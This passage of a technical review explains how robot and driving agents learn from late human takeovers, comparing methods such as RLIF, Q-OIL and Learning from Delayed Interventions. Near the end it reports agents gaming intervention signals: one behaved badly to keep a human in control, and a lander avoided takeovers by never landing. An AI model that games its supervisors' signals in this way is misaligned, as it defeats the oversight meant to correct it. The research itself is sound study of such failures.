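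This rule finds a step where the situation still looked normal, and that step can come slightly after the fault. At step 3 of the constructed example, the car has already made its mistake but has hardly moved off course. A correction there would be small and useful, though it wouldn't show what to do at step 0. People also have to reset the scene by hand, picking up the fallen mug or the spilled marbles. This can't be done for a car in traffic, where the nearest substitute is a replay in a simulator.

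In *RaC* (2025), a system for long manipulation tasks, the operator steers the robot back to a familiar position before correcting it, rather than using a rewind button. An on-screen map guides the operator by showing where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.

### Dropping the first actions after a takeover

The supervisor's first actions after taking over are often poor ones to copy, because the person may hesitate or jerk the controls while adjusting to the robot's position. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that leaves these actions out when training up to 96 robots. Its operators first improve the policy through takeovers, as in HG-DAgger. Each training example is a run of 30 actions, about one second, and is normally used only if a person supplied all 30. The system then discards the first few examples from every takeover.

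This filter removes scarce data when takeovers are short. Even before filtering, a takeover of 45 actions contains only 16 complete runs of 30, and a takeover that lasts less than a second usually contains none. In the constructed example, dropping the first half-second would remove steps 20 to 24, when the car is closest to the kerb and the agent most needs to see a recovery. The filter is better suited to robots that can pause safely than to cars in an emergency.

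The same system skips the examples with the largest training loss in each batch, after its designers found that 5% to 10% of samples had unusually large losses. They acknowledge that a large loss does not prove that the person acted wrongly. The person may instead have done the opposite of what the policy would have done, so this filter may discard the most important corrections.

When a run fails, the designers assume the operator may have marked the failure late. They ignore the last 10 frames (a third of a second) and search successful runs for situations similar to those in the preceding segment, which lasts at most three seconds. The robots then practice those successful stretches more often. Because this method penalizes nothing, choosing the wrong segment only wastes some practice. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

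A supervisor's hesitant first action does extra harm in backtracking, which spreads that action over the whole queue. If the supervisor in the example had jerked the wheel to −0.84 before settling at −0.42, every rewritten label at $M = 21$ would be twice as strong. An engineer can reduce this risk by interpolating toward the median of the first few actions instead. The median may still be an unreliable target, because in *Q-OIL* the person's action was often no better than the robot's.

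## Working out which steps in a long window were at fault

A window long enough to include the fault also includes many harmless steps. When Zhu and colleagues trained Expert Intervention Learning on late takeovers, it did poorly whether they marked all of the last 30 steps as bad or marked only the last five as bad and everything else as good. They concluded that no single label fits such a mix of good and bad steps. Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, estimates a separate cost for each step by comparing stretches of driving that ended in a takeover with stretches that did not.

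### The tolerance and the report of lateness

The method assumes the accumulated-error trigger, in which the supervisor takes over when the costs of the last $w$ steps add up to more than a tolerance $\alpha$. In the constructed example, suppose the wrong turn at step 0 has a cost of 2 and each drifting step has a cost of 0.5. A supervisor with a tolerance of 6 would decide to take over at step 9, when the total reaches 6.5. A distracted supervisor with a tolerance of 8 would wait until step 13, when the total reaches 8.5.

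The log doesn't contain the tolerance, so supervisors report it by rating how late each takeover was:

| Level | State of the agent at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation or a slight slowdown |
| 2 | It will crash within 10 steps, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear chance to finish |
| 3 | The run will end unless the supervisor acts at once |
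| 4 | It has crashed, or the supervisor has control but can't save the run |

The levels are a poor measure of delay in seconds, but this method only needs the tolerances in the right order.

*MILE* (2025) proposes a different trigger: people take over when their own action seems much better than the one they expect from the robot. This accounts for supervisors who foresee trouble and step in early. But the trigger depends only on the current situation and the supervisor's expectations, so it doesn't help an engineer find which earlier steps were at fault.

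### Ranking two segments

Each comparison uses two segments of $w$ steps, possibly from different runs, one that ended in a takeover and one that did not. The takeover segment counts as the costlier one if its level is at least as high as the other's, because its total cost must have exceeded its tolerance, while the other segment's total stayed within a tolerance that was no higher.

A level 3 takeover therefore ranks above uninterrupted segments at levels 1, 2 and 3, but not above those at level 4, because such an inattentive supervisor could have let something worse pass. So uninterrupted driving is most informative when the supervisor was paying attention. An uninterrupted segment has no takeover to rate, so its level presumably comes from the target lateness the researchers set for each run.

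The cost function $c(s,a)$ learns from these rankings through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. The predicted probability that segment $i$ is costlier than segment $j$ is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

where $C_i$ is the sum of the estimated costs of the steps in segment $i$. Training minimizes $-\ln P(i>j)$ over the pairs that the rule can rank. An implementation should skip all other pairs, because failing to meet the condition isn't evidence for the opposite order.

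### How rankings single out one step

In an invented case, segments are three steps long and every supervisor has the same tolerance. In one segment, the car turned toward the kerb, braked for a junction and drove straight, and then the supervisor took over. Two other segments passed without a takeover. In one the car drove straight throughout, and in the other it braked twice and then drove straight.

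The table shows the loss for three ways of dividing the blame. Driving straight always costs 0.

| Cost of turning | Cost of braking | Loss against "straight, straight, straight" | Loss against "brake, brake, straight" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.10 |

The all-straight segment can't separate turning from braking, because all three divisions fit it equally well. The segment with two brakings rules out braking, because if braking were to blame, that segment would have been worse than the one that led to the takeover. The training has therefore identified the turn as the step at fault, although nobody labeled any individual step.

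This fails when two steps always occur together. If the car brakes whenever it turns toward the kerb, and at no other time, every segment contains both actions or neither. The comparisons then depend only on the combined cost of the two actions, so all three divisions in the table have the same loss. More data of the same kind won't help. Zhu and colleagues also penalize large parameters, which would split the blame evenly in a simple lookup table of costs. To show that braking wasn't at fault, the engineer needs a run in which the car brakes without turning.

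The two-second example has this problem. The drift in steps 1 to 13 nearly always follows a wrong turn, so the two will share the blame, which does little harm because both are at fault. But the correct steering in steps 14 to 19 also follows a drift, and it appears in uninterrupted segments only if the supervisor sometimes lets the car recover. If the supervisor always takes over, the rankings alone can't show that this steering wasn't at fault.

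### Anchoring the costs and training the policy

Rankings also leave the overall level of the costs open. Both segments have the same length, so adding the same amount to every step's cost changes no comparison. Zhu and colleagues fix the level with a second loss, which they apply only where the supervisor acted:

$$L_{\text{expert}} = \big(c(s, a^*+\epsilon) - \lVert\epsilon\rVert\big)^2$$

Here $a^*$ is the supervisor's action and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The loss trains the cost function to assign zero cost to the supervisor's action and higher costs to actions further from it.

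This loss can keep the correct steering at the end of the example from being blamed. At step 20 the supervisor steers away from the kerb, so that action gets a cost of zero. If the cost function generalizes to nearby states, it will also give a low cost to the car's similar action at step 19, even though that action came just before a takeover.

The full loss for the cost function is $\beta$ times the ranking loss, plus the noisy-expert loss and the penalty on large parameters. The policy then trains on

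$$L_\pi = c(s,\pi(s))^2 + \lVert \pi(s) - a^*\rVert^2$$

plus a similar penalty. The cost term applies in every state and the cloning term only where the supervisor acted. The cost term therefore gives the agent a lesson for step 0, where the log has no demonstration. If the cost function rates turning toward the kerb as expensive and holding the wheel straight as cheap, training moves the policy toward holding it straight.

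Squaring the cost makes the anchoring more important, because if the estimated costs drifted below zero, squaring them would push the policy away from the actions with the lowest estimated costs. The cost function must also estimate the cost of holding straight at step 0, which it can learn only from similar states where the supervisor drove or the agent acted correctly.

Zhu and colleagues trained the cost function only after collecting all the data. During collection, they retrained the agent by cloning the supervisor's actions, much as in HG-DAgger. An engineer could therefore apply the method to an existing log if the supervisors can still rate their takeovers.

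### Results in simulated driving

People supervised the agent in three simple two-dimensional driving simulations. In Highway, the agent had to drive as far as possible through traffic on a four-lane road. In Roundabout, it had to take the correct exit, and in Intersection, it had to turn left across traffic. A run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

The evaluation included two partial versions of the method. One used only the noisy-expert loss. The other added comparisons that the researchers asked for directly, and there were at least as many of these as there were takeovers.

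| Method | Highway: failed | Highway: distance | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failed | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 34% | 928 | 72.2% | 23.6% | 51.3% | 39.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 | 61.2% | 36.2% | 52.0% | 44.9% |
| Direct comparisons | 83% | 513 | 65.4% | 31.9% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| Noisy-expert loss only | 84% | 381 | 56.3% | 40.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
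| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 130 | 61.0% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 43.8% |

The advantage was largest on Highway, which also had the most takeovers (over 2,200). On Intersection, the methods nearly tied on completion. The researchers suggest that the simulator limits this score, because other cars crash into each other and block the road. The agent can then only avoid crashing too, and the agent trained with Learning from Delayed Interventions did this somewhat more often.

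Expert Intervention Learning drove fastest on Highway and failed in every run. Zhu and colleagues say this happened because the method labels steps outside the window as "good", so when takeovers are late, training encourages some mistakes. On Roundabout, however, it had the second-lowest failure rate despite late takeovers.

The researchers also removed or changed parts of the method on Highway:

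| Version | Failed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34% | 928 |
| Several cost functions instead of one | 28% | 970 |
| No extra unsupervised runs | 50% | 833 |
| Target lateness instead of the supervisors' ratings | 58% | 706 |
| No noisy-expert loss | 99% | 381 |

Neither source of information was enough alone. The agent failed in 34% of runs with both, 84% with only the noisy-expert loss, and 99% without that loss.

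The extra unsupervised runs make the comparison with HG-DAgger less fair. Nobody intervened in these runs, so HG-DAgger has no supervisor actions to learn from. The researchers automatically rated every failed run in this set as level 4. The fairer comparison is between failure rates of 50% and 85%, which is still a large difference.

Greater caution doesn't seem to explain the result. The agent drove about 5% slower than the HG-DAgger agent, but the agent trained only with the noisy-expert loss drove even slower and failed in 84% of runs.

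### The cost of delay itself

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay alone with Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of supervisor data with low, average and high delay, and the average rewards were 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343 respectively. This is the most direct evidence in their work that agents learn less from late corrections than from prompt ones. The driving experiments don't show how much harm delay does, because they don't vary it on its own.

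Learning from Delayed Interventions reached 3,863 on the high-delay data with only 150 takeovers, closing about 60% of the gap between HG-DAgger's high-delay and low-delay results. The version with direct comparisons reached 3,739, and the difference between the two versions is well within the spread of the results.

A person can't steer a humanoid with so many joints, so a program decided when to take over. It used the method's own trigger, with the squared difference between the agent's action and an expert policy's as the cost of each step. The noisy-expert loss also trains for a cost that grows with distance from the expert's action, so the test favors the method in both its trigger and its cost. Human takeovers on a slow or ambiguous task could fit the method much less well.

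All the experiments were run in simulation. The researchers describe a single expert and don't say how many supervisors took part. They gave the supervisor a target delay that increased as the agent improved, so some of the delay was deliberate. Performance depended heavily on the ratings, and a supervisor who rates late takeovers as prompt will produce false rankings.

The experiments also don't test whether the estimated cost is highest at the step where the fault occurred. They measure how well the agent drives, and a cost function can improve driving without correctly identifying when faults occurred. An engineer could test this directly by planting faults and checking whether the cost rises at the planted step or only later, when the consequences become visible.

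### Counting how often a step precedes trouble

A simpler approach is to count how often each kind of step appears in good and bad segments. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to mark a segment as unsafe if anything in it was unsafe. They then give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, its estimate that an action $a$ in a state $s$ is safe approaches

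$$p(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)}$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ are how often the step appears in safe and unsafe segments. Steps below one half count as unsafe.

The method can wrongly blame a harmless step that usually comes before trouble. Suppose that three segments of "turn, brake, straight" ended in takeovers, while one of "brake, straight, straight" and one of "straight, straight, straight" did not. Braking appears in one safe segment and three unsafe ones, so it scores 25% and the method blames it. Ranking segments against each other would handle this case better. When a takeover segment is compared with "brake, straight, straight", braking appears once on each side and cancels out, so the extra cost has to come from the turn.

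Chirra and colleagues prove that their method can mark safe steps as unsafe in this way but never marks unsafe steps as safe. The proof assumes an evaluator who never misses anything unsafe. Supervisors do miss things, so the guarantee doesn't apply to takeover logs.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses verdicts on whole runs or on their opening parts. Its model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the probability that the run is still acceptable. A factor well below 1 indicates that the step was at fault. The method works without a known tolerance, but the researchers state that it doesn't uniquely recover the true costs.

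In their tests, the blame tended to peak where the hidden total cost crossed its limit. In a takeover log, that point would be close to the supervisor's decision. In the constructed example, the blame might peak around step 13, the step that finally prompted the takeover, although the trouble began at step 0.

They also tested wrong labels on four simulated robots. With 5% of the labels wrong, one robot's average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9, above the limit of 25, while the other three stayed within the limit even at 10%. In a small test with a human evaluator, a simulated runner stayed upright in 67% of 30 test runs, compared with 50% of 30 runs for Chirra and colleagues' method.

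### Finding the fault in a recording

All of these methods infer blame from patterns across many runs. Other methods examine one recording at a time and can use what happened later in it. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines the start of a failure as the earliest moment at which a robot leaves every workable path to its goal and never gets back to one. In one of the paper's recordings, a gripper opens too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds.

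Their system uses changes in the gripper and arm readings to choose which moments to examine, then asks a vision-language model to explain what went wrong. It identified the start of a failure to within half a second in 71% of short recordings (12 seconds on average) and 40% of long ones (54 seconds on average). Without the robot's readings, accuracy on the short recordings fell to 31%, so a log that keeps only video loses much of the evidence.

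Dong and colleagues also tested whether shifting late alarms by a fixed amount could locate the start of a fault. They ran automatic failure detectors on the recordings and shifted each detector's alarms by its median error. For detectors trained without fault times, fewer than 9% of the corrected alarms fell within half a second of the true start, because the errors varied by several seconds. These alarms came from machines, but subtracting an average delay from every human takeover has the same problem.

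People can mark these moments consistently if they have clear rules. Dong and colleagues' six annotators differed by an average of 0.05 seconds. This shows that they applied the rules in the same way, but it doesn't show that the rules find the cause. For example, when a robot gets stuck, the rule marks the failure at the moment a time limit runs out. *FailPoint-X* allows for more doubt by marking an interval, from the earliest frame at which the failure may have begun to one by which it had certainly happened.

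Unlike in these recordings, a takeover cuts the run short, so nobody knows whether the robot would have recovered if the supervisor had waited. This is a difficulty because Dong and colleagues' definition applies only to runs that ended in failure.

Models that score a robot's progress are less precise when the largest drop in their score is used to time a failure. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model without task-specific training missed by an average of 25% of the run's length. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, missed by 30%. On a 12-second run, those errors are three seconds or more. One model's score dropped near the true fault, but it had dropped by more earlier, during normal operation.

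In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) avoid choosing an exact step. They train a mistake detector on takeovers of a sandwich-making robot, labeling the last 1.5 seconds before each takeover as a mistake and leaving out the 3.5 seconds before that. In the constructed example, this method marks the same steps as the 15-step window of Expert Intervention Learning, but it would not count the fault at step 0 as good.

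Adding these labels to hand-made ones raised the share of held-out takeovers that the detector flagged in advance from 35% to 95%. The median warning came 2.4 seconds before the operator acted. But the test measures agreement with the operator's timing, and the researchers acknowledge that the detector still responds several seconds after the true failure.

A reviewer who can use later footage may also blame an action that looked harmless at the time. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) lets a model look ahead in the recording, but the model must justify stepping in using only evidence available by the chosen moment. In the constructed example, this rule would favor a point around step 8, when the drift becomes visible. That is a reasonable place to start a correction, but it is too late to identify the step at fault.

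The level of detail in the feedback matters too. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested AI agents that write and repair programs for robots. On a tool-hanging task, an agent kept blaming the final reaching movement, and the robot succeeded in only 7% of tests. When the agent also received the result of each stage of the task, it found an earlier error and success rose to 90%. Finer, motion-by-motion records were less useful because they left out errors of perception.

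### Changing a step and running it again

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a label based on a software agent's finished transcript can't distinguish a step that caused the failure from one that merely accompanied it. If two steps always occur together, reading more transcripts won't show which one was at fault. The remedy is to change the suspect step and run the task again.

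*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests a step taken by a language-model agent by drawing a new action for that step from the same agent, letting the run continue, and measuring how much the outcomes change. For steps that affect one another, it estimates each one's contribution with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a step to different combinations of the others. The paper checked the method against artificial cases with known causes.

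For a robot, this requires a simulator that can restore the recorded situation, as *FailPoint-X* does for its test failures. In the constructed example, holding the wheel straight at step 0 would prevent the takeover, but changing the steering at steps 14 to 19 would not, because the supervisor has already decided to take over. The test would therefore not count those six steps as faults. The simulator also needs a substitute for the supervisor to determine whether a takeover would still happen. If the substitute reacts to the car's position at step 20 and ignores the time needed to move a hand, the test would wrongly count those six steps as faults.

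## Passing blame and credit back through a value function

An engineer who has logs but no simulator can use a value function to assign blame. Temporal-difference learning passes a penalty given at the takeover back to earlier steps, so nobody has to mark the fault step or measure the delay.

### RLIF

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the agent a reward of −1 for its last action before a takeover and 0 for every other step, including the supervisor's. (The name stands for "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback".) There is no reward for the task itself. In simplified form, the critic moves its estimate $Q(s_t,a_t)$ toward

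$$r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is −1 if the supervisor takes over at step $t+1$ and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the action that the agent's current policy would choose next. The policy then shifts toward actions with higher estimates.

The supervisor's corrections don't have to be good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent trained to avoid the takeover penalty, rather than to copy the driver, can learn to stay out of such situations. The supervisor can also signal a takeover without driving.

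What does have to be good is the supervisor's judgment of when to step in. Luo and colleagues model it as

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s)) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ is how the supervisor would act, $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is how the supervisor rates actions, $\delta$ is how much worse than their own action they will tolerate, and $\beta$ is close to 1 (0.95, for example). Because rating and acting are separate, the model can represent a supervisor who drives poorly but judges driving well. But the model does not include a delay, because a takeover depends only on the current state and action. In the *Q-OIL* study, a trigger of this type predicted people's takeovers less well than stalled progress did.

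Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy $\tilde\pi$ falls short of the best possible one:

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\ V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$V$ is the expected total reward on the real task, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the trained policy's choices differ from the supervisor's. Ignoring the last term, the agent does at least as well as the better of the supervisor's own policy and the policy that underlies the supervisor's ratings. The corresponding bound for DAgger includes only the supervisor's own policy. Neither bound covers late takeovers, because the proofs assume that the supervisor responds to the current action.

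In simulation, Luo and colleagues tested supervisors of three skill levels on each task. The averages below are success rates for the pen task and, for the other two, scores on a scale where 100 is a reference expert:

| Task | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walking | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

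A score of 90.9 with random takeovers is surprising, because random penalties don't depend on how well the agent is hopping. One possible reason is that training started from 50 recorded expert runs, all with a reward of 0, while the agent's own steps were penalized. The critic could then learn that acting like the expert is safe, whatever the timing of the takeovers. The difference between the first two columns is therefore a better measure of the effect of timing than the comparison with HG-DAgger.

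Another test varied the supervisor's judgment. For a supervisor who walked at only about 20% of the expert's level, RLIF scored 103 with ratings from a strong policy, 67 with ratings from a mediocre one and 34 with ratings from a poor one.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm that worked from camera images. It fitted a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. After seven rounds on another task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. These takeovers included whatever delay the operator had, but the researchers didn't measure it, and each run lasted at most five seconds. (The next section covers how RLIF does when researchers add delay.)

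### How far the penalty reaches

In the constructed example, RLIF puts the penalty on step 19, the last one before the takeover. If nothing after the takeover adds a reward or a penalty, the value of the wrong turn at step 0 is

$$-\gamma^{19} = -0.83 \ \text{ for } \gamma = 0.99, \qquad -0.14 \ \text{ for } \gamma = 0.9$$

With the lower discount factor, an error of 0.1 or 0.2 in the critic's estimates would hide the penalty. Luo and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99. Their robot acted 10 times a second for at most 50 steps, so even a penalty on the last step would still have 61% of its full size when passed back to the first step.

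A discount factor means little without the number of steps per second. To keep at least half of the penalty over a delay of $k$ steps, the engineer needs

$$\gamma \ge 0.5^{1/k}$$

Keeping half of the penalty across a two-second delay requires a discount factor of 0.966 at 10 steps a second and 0.993 at 50. If the supervisor of a slow robot takes control 90 seconds after the fault, a factor of 0.99 at 10 steps a second leaves about 0.01% of the penalty, and keeping half would require a factor of 0.9992.

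The critic needs time to reach these final values. If it works through the log in order, the penalty takes 20 passes to get from step 19 to step 0. RLIF speeds this up by reusing old steps, with up to 15 updates for each new step in simulation and four on the robot. A higher discount factor can also require more data. Luo and colleagues' upper limit on the number of samples grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 1,000 times larger at $\gamma = 0.99$ than at $\gamma = 0.9$. Actual training may need far fewer samples.

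### Blame is a gap between actions

A low value doesn't mean that an action was wrong. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the lowest value in the example is −1, and it belongs to step 19, where the car was steering correctly. The value says only that a takeover is coming. To find out whether the action was to blame, the engineer has to compare it with what else the car could have done at the same step:

| Step | What the car did | Value of that action | Value of the best alternative | Gap |
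|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Drove straight | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | Turned toward the kerb | −0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 8 | Held the drifting course | −0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 13 | Held the drifting course | −0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 14 | Steered back | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 19 | Steered back | −1 | −1 | 0 |

At step 0 the car could have avoided the takeover by holding the wheel straight, and until step 13 it could still have corrected its course. From step 14 the supervisor has decided to take over, so every action leads to the same penalty and none deserves blame. Driving straight at step −10 isn't to blame either, because the car would have made the same mistake at step 0 whatever it did at step −10. A window or a density can't make these distinctions, since both assign blame by how long before the takeover an action occurred.

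The gap also filters out takeovers the agent didn't cause. In Luo and colleagues' model with $\beta = 0.95$, the supervisor takes over at 5% of steps for no reason, so even a perfect policy has a value of about −5 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But a bad action raises the chance of a takeover at that step from 5% to 95%, so the gap is still 0.9.

In the table, step 13 gets slightly more blame than step 0, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it gets about four times as much (0.53 compared with 0.14). These values assume that the car keeps drifting as it did in the log. Once the car has learned to correct itself at step 13, turning toward the kerb no longer leads to a takeover, so the gap at step 0 disappears. If the correction works nine times out of ten, a tenth of the gap remains. RLIF can therefore settle on a policy that drifts and recovers just in time. The timing of the supervisor's takeovers doesn't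 reward anything better, so an engineer who wants the car to stay on course has to reward that separately.

### When the log has no alternative

The gap at step 0 depends on the value of holding the wheel straight, which the car didn't do. If the policy turns toward the kerb every time it reaches that state, the log contains no example of the alternative. The critic still estimates a value for it, but that estimate is a guess based on other states. Training then moves the policy toward whichever untried action has the highest estimate, which may be too high.

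RLIF partly avoids this by collecting new runs after every round. If the critic overrates an untried action, the agent tries it, and the next takeover corrects the estimate. This correction isn't possible with a fixed log. Luo and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed also grows with a coefficient that is large when the data seldom include what a good policy would do.

The missing example most likely comes from the first batch of expert driving. If an expert drove the same stretch of road and held the wheel straight, those steps enter the log with a reward of 0 and give the critic an example to compare with the turn.

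### The decision that the agent cannot see

Steps 14 to 19 have a gap of zero only if the critic's input includes the fact that the supervisor has already decided to take over. The car's state, such as its position and speed, doesn't include this. A car beside the kerb can avoid the takeover by steering away if the supervisor is still watching, but not if the supervisor's hand is already moving.

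The critic therefore learns an average of the two cases. Suppose the supervisor has already decided to take over in 80% of visits to a state. If the car's choice of action there is independent of that decision, the right action still has the highest estimated value, but its lead over the other actions shrinks to a fifth of its true size.

In the example, however, the car's choice does go together with the supervisor's decision. The car holds its course during steps 8 to 13, before the decision, and steers back during steps 14 to 19, after it. A neural network treats similar positions alike. If it treats all of these steps as one situation, its average values are:

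| Action near the kerb | Average value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Average value, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the drifting course (steps 8–13) | −0.92 | −0.42 |
| Steer back (steps 14–19) | −0.98 | −0.78 |

Drifting gets a higher value than correcting only because the car drifted first. This error is small at a discount factor of 0.99 and large at 0.9, so lowering the discount factor to keep blame near the takeover would make the error worse. The supervisor's steps counteract this error, since they also steer away from the kerb and receive no penalty. Which effect is larger depends on how many such steps the log contains and how finely the network separates positions.

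In Zhu and colleagues' trigger model, the penalty for an action also depends on earlier errors and on the supervisor's tolerance. The update rule for $Q$, however, assumes that the state and action alone determine the penalty.

### Adding history to the state

One remedy is to give the critic the missing information. If the supervisor responds to the last two seconds, the state can include the last two seconds:

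$$\tilde{s}_t = (s_{t-w}, a_{t-w}, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)$$

The critic can then distinguish a car that has drifted for 1.4 seconds from one that has just begun to drift. It can learn that a takeover usually follows a long drift, whatever the car does next, and stop assigning blame to the correction.

The history doesn't fully show when a supervisor decides to take over, because a distracted supervisor and an attentive one may see the same two seconds and decide at different times. If the controls record when a hand first touches them, the engineer can also give the critic that signal. The policy doesn't need the signal, because the engineer can discard the critic after training.

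Using twenty camera images instead of one also makes the critic harder to train, and few runs share exactly the same history. A short summary may work better, such as the total deviation from the lane over the last two seconds, or recent progress toward the goal. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries for a related purpose. Its value-based agent decides whether a robot's own policy or an automatic helper should have control. The agent receives the current image and a record of the last few stretches of control: which one had it, for how long, how far the arm moved and what forces it met. The system averaged 89.67% success over five real tasks, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives, but this doesn't show how much the history contributed.

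A simpler remedy is to move the penalty. If the engineer puts the −1 on step 13 instead of step 19, the correct steering in steps 14 to 19 gets a value of 0, because temporal-difference learning carries a penalty only backward. The value at step 0 becomes −0.88 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A penalty anywhere from step 0 to step 13 would spare the correct steps and still reach the fault, which allows a shift of 0.6 to 1.9 seconds. With a longer shift, the penalty would land before the fault and never reach it. A fixed lag that places all the blame on one step has to be much more precise. Luo and colleagues always penalize the last step, so their results don't show how well a shifted penalty works in practice.

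The engineer also has to specify how the critic treats what happens after the takeover. If the engineer marks the takeover as the end of the run, the critic assigns no value to anything later. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, this choice alone taught a simulated lunar lander to avoid takeovers and ruined its landings, even though every reward was zero.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) also reports that an RLIF agent avoided takeovers on this task by staying off the ground.

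### When a rescue rewards the mistake

The opposite error occurs when a method rewards the supervisor's actions. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary experiment that gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The agent learned to behave badly all the time so that the human would always be in control.

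In the car example, suppose the supervisor drives for 20 steps after the takeover and each step earns +1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, these rewards are worth 18.2 at step 20. Once the car has learned to prefer the supervisor's actions there, temporal-difference learning carries this value back to step 0. Turning toward the kerb at step 0 is then worth 14.9, while holding the wheel straight earns nothing because it avoids the takeover.

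Penalizing the agent's rejected actions instead isn't straightforward. During a takeover the agent still proposes actions, but the car doesn't carry them out. Nobody knows what state they would have led to, so the critic has no next-state value to update from.

### The two critics in *Q-OIL*

*Q-OIL* keeps a bonus for the supervisor's actions but stops it from traveling back. The method assumes that the task has a reward of its own, such as 1 for success. It trains two critics on the same log, with these targets:

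$$Q_{\text{TD}}: \quad r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{Opt}}: \quad r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')$$

The bonus $b$ applies only to steps under human control. The first critic learns the value of the task without the bonus. The second critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next step from the first critic, so the bonus can't pass back to earlier steps. The policy follows the second critic and also copies the supervisor's actions with a weight of about 0.1.

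In the car example, steering away from the kerb at step 20 gets the bonus, while the actions at steps 0 to 19 don't, so the agent has a reason to try what the supervisor did but not to cause the problem that the supervisor corrected.

The researchers illustrate this with a 20-by-20 grid, in which an agent has to travel from a fixed start to a fixed goal while a noisy expert sometimes takes over. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, so the values no longer pointed toward the goal and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose toward the goal and the agent reached it.

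They also varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot tasks, with the progress model as the supervisor. Success with two critics stayed stable throughout, while with one critic it fell as the bonus grew. The car example suggests why small bonuses did less harm. With one critic and 20 supervised steps, a bonus of 0.01 adds about 0.15 to the value of the mistake, which is small next to a task reward of 1, whereas a bonus of 0.5 adds about 7.4.

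The researchers expect the bonus to fade as takeovers become rare. This holds where the agent later takes the same actions itself, because the log then contains many copies of those actions without the bonus. In states the agent rarely revisits, the old takeover steps keep their bonus as long as they stay in the log.

When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, *Q-OIL* had the highest success rates, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. The clearest test of the bonus comes from two tasks with a two-armed robot, because the alternative there was the same kind of training without the bonus:

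| Task | Success with the bonus | Success without | Human control with the bonus | Human control without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% of steps | 25.2% of steps |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% of steps | 23.8% of steps |

The first row rests on 30 test runs for each method and the second on only 10. Neither experiment varied the supervisor's delay.

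*Q-OIL* prevents misplaced credit, but the agent learns that turning toward the kerb was a mistake only if the turn lowers the task reward. If the supervisor always rescues the car and the car then learns to rescue itself, the turn may barely lower that reward.

### Outcome labels after the last takeover

Many robot systems record only whether each run succeeded. If a supervisor rescues a run and it ends well, labeling every step "success" credits the mistake that made the rescue necessary, even without a bonus. Labeling every step "failure" blames the supervisor's correction if the run fails later.

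*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) gives a simple rule for which steps are labeled with a run's outcome. If the run had no takeover, all of its steps get the label. Otherwise, only the agent's steps after the last takeover get it, and the agent's earlier steps stay in the log without a label. The supervisor's steps never get the outcome label, but the agent learns to copy them.

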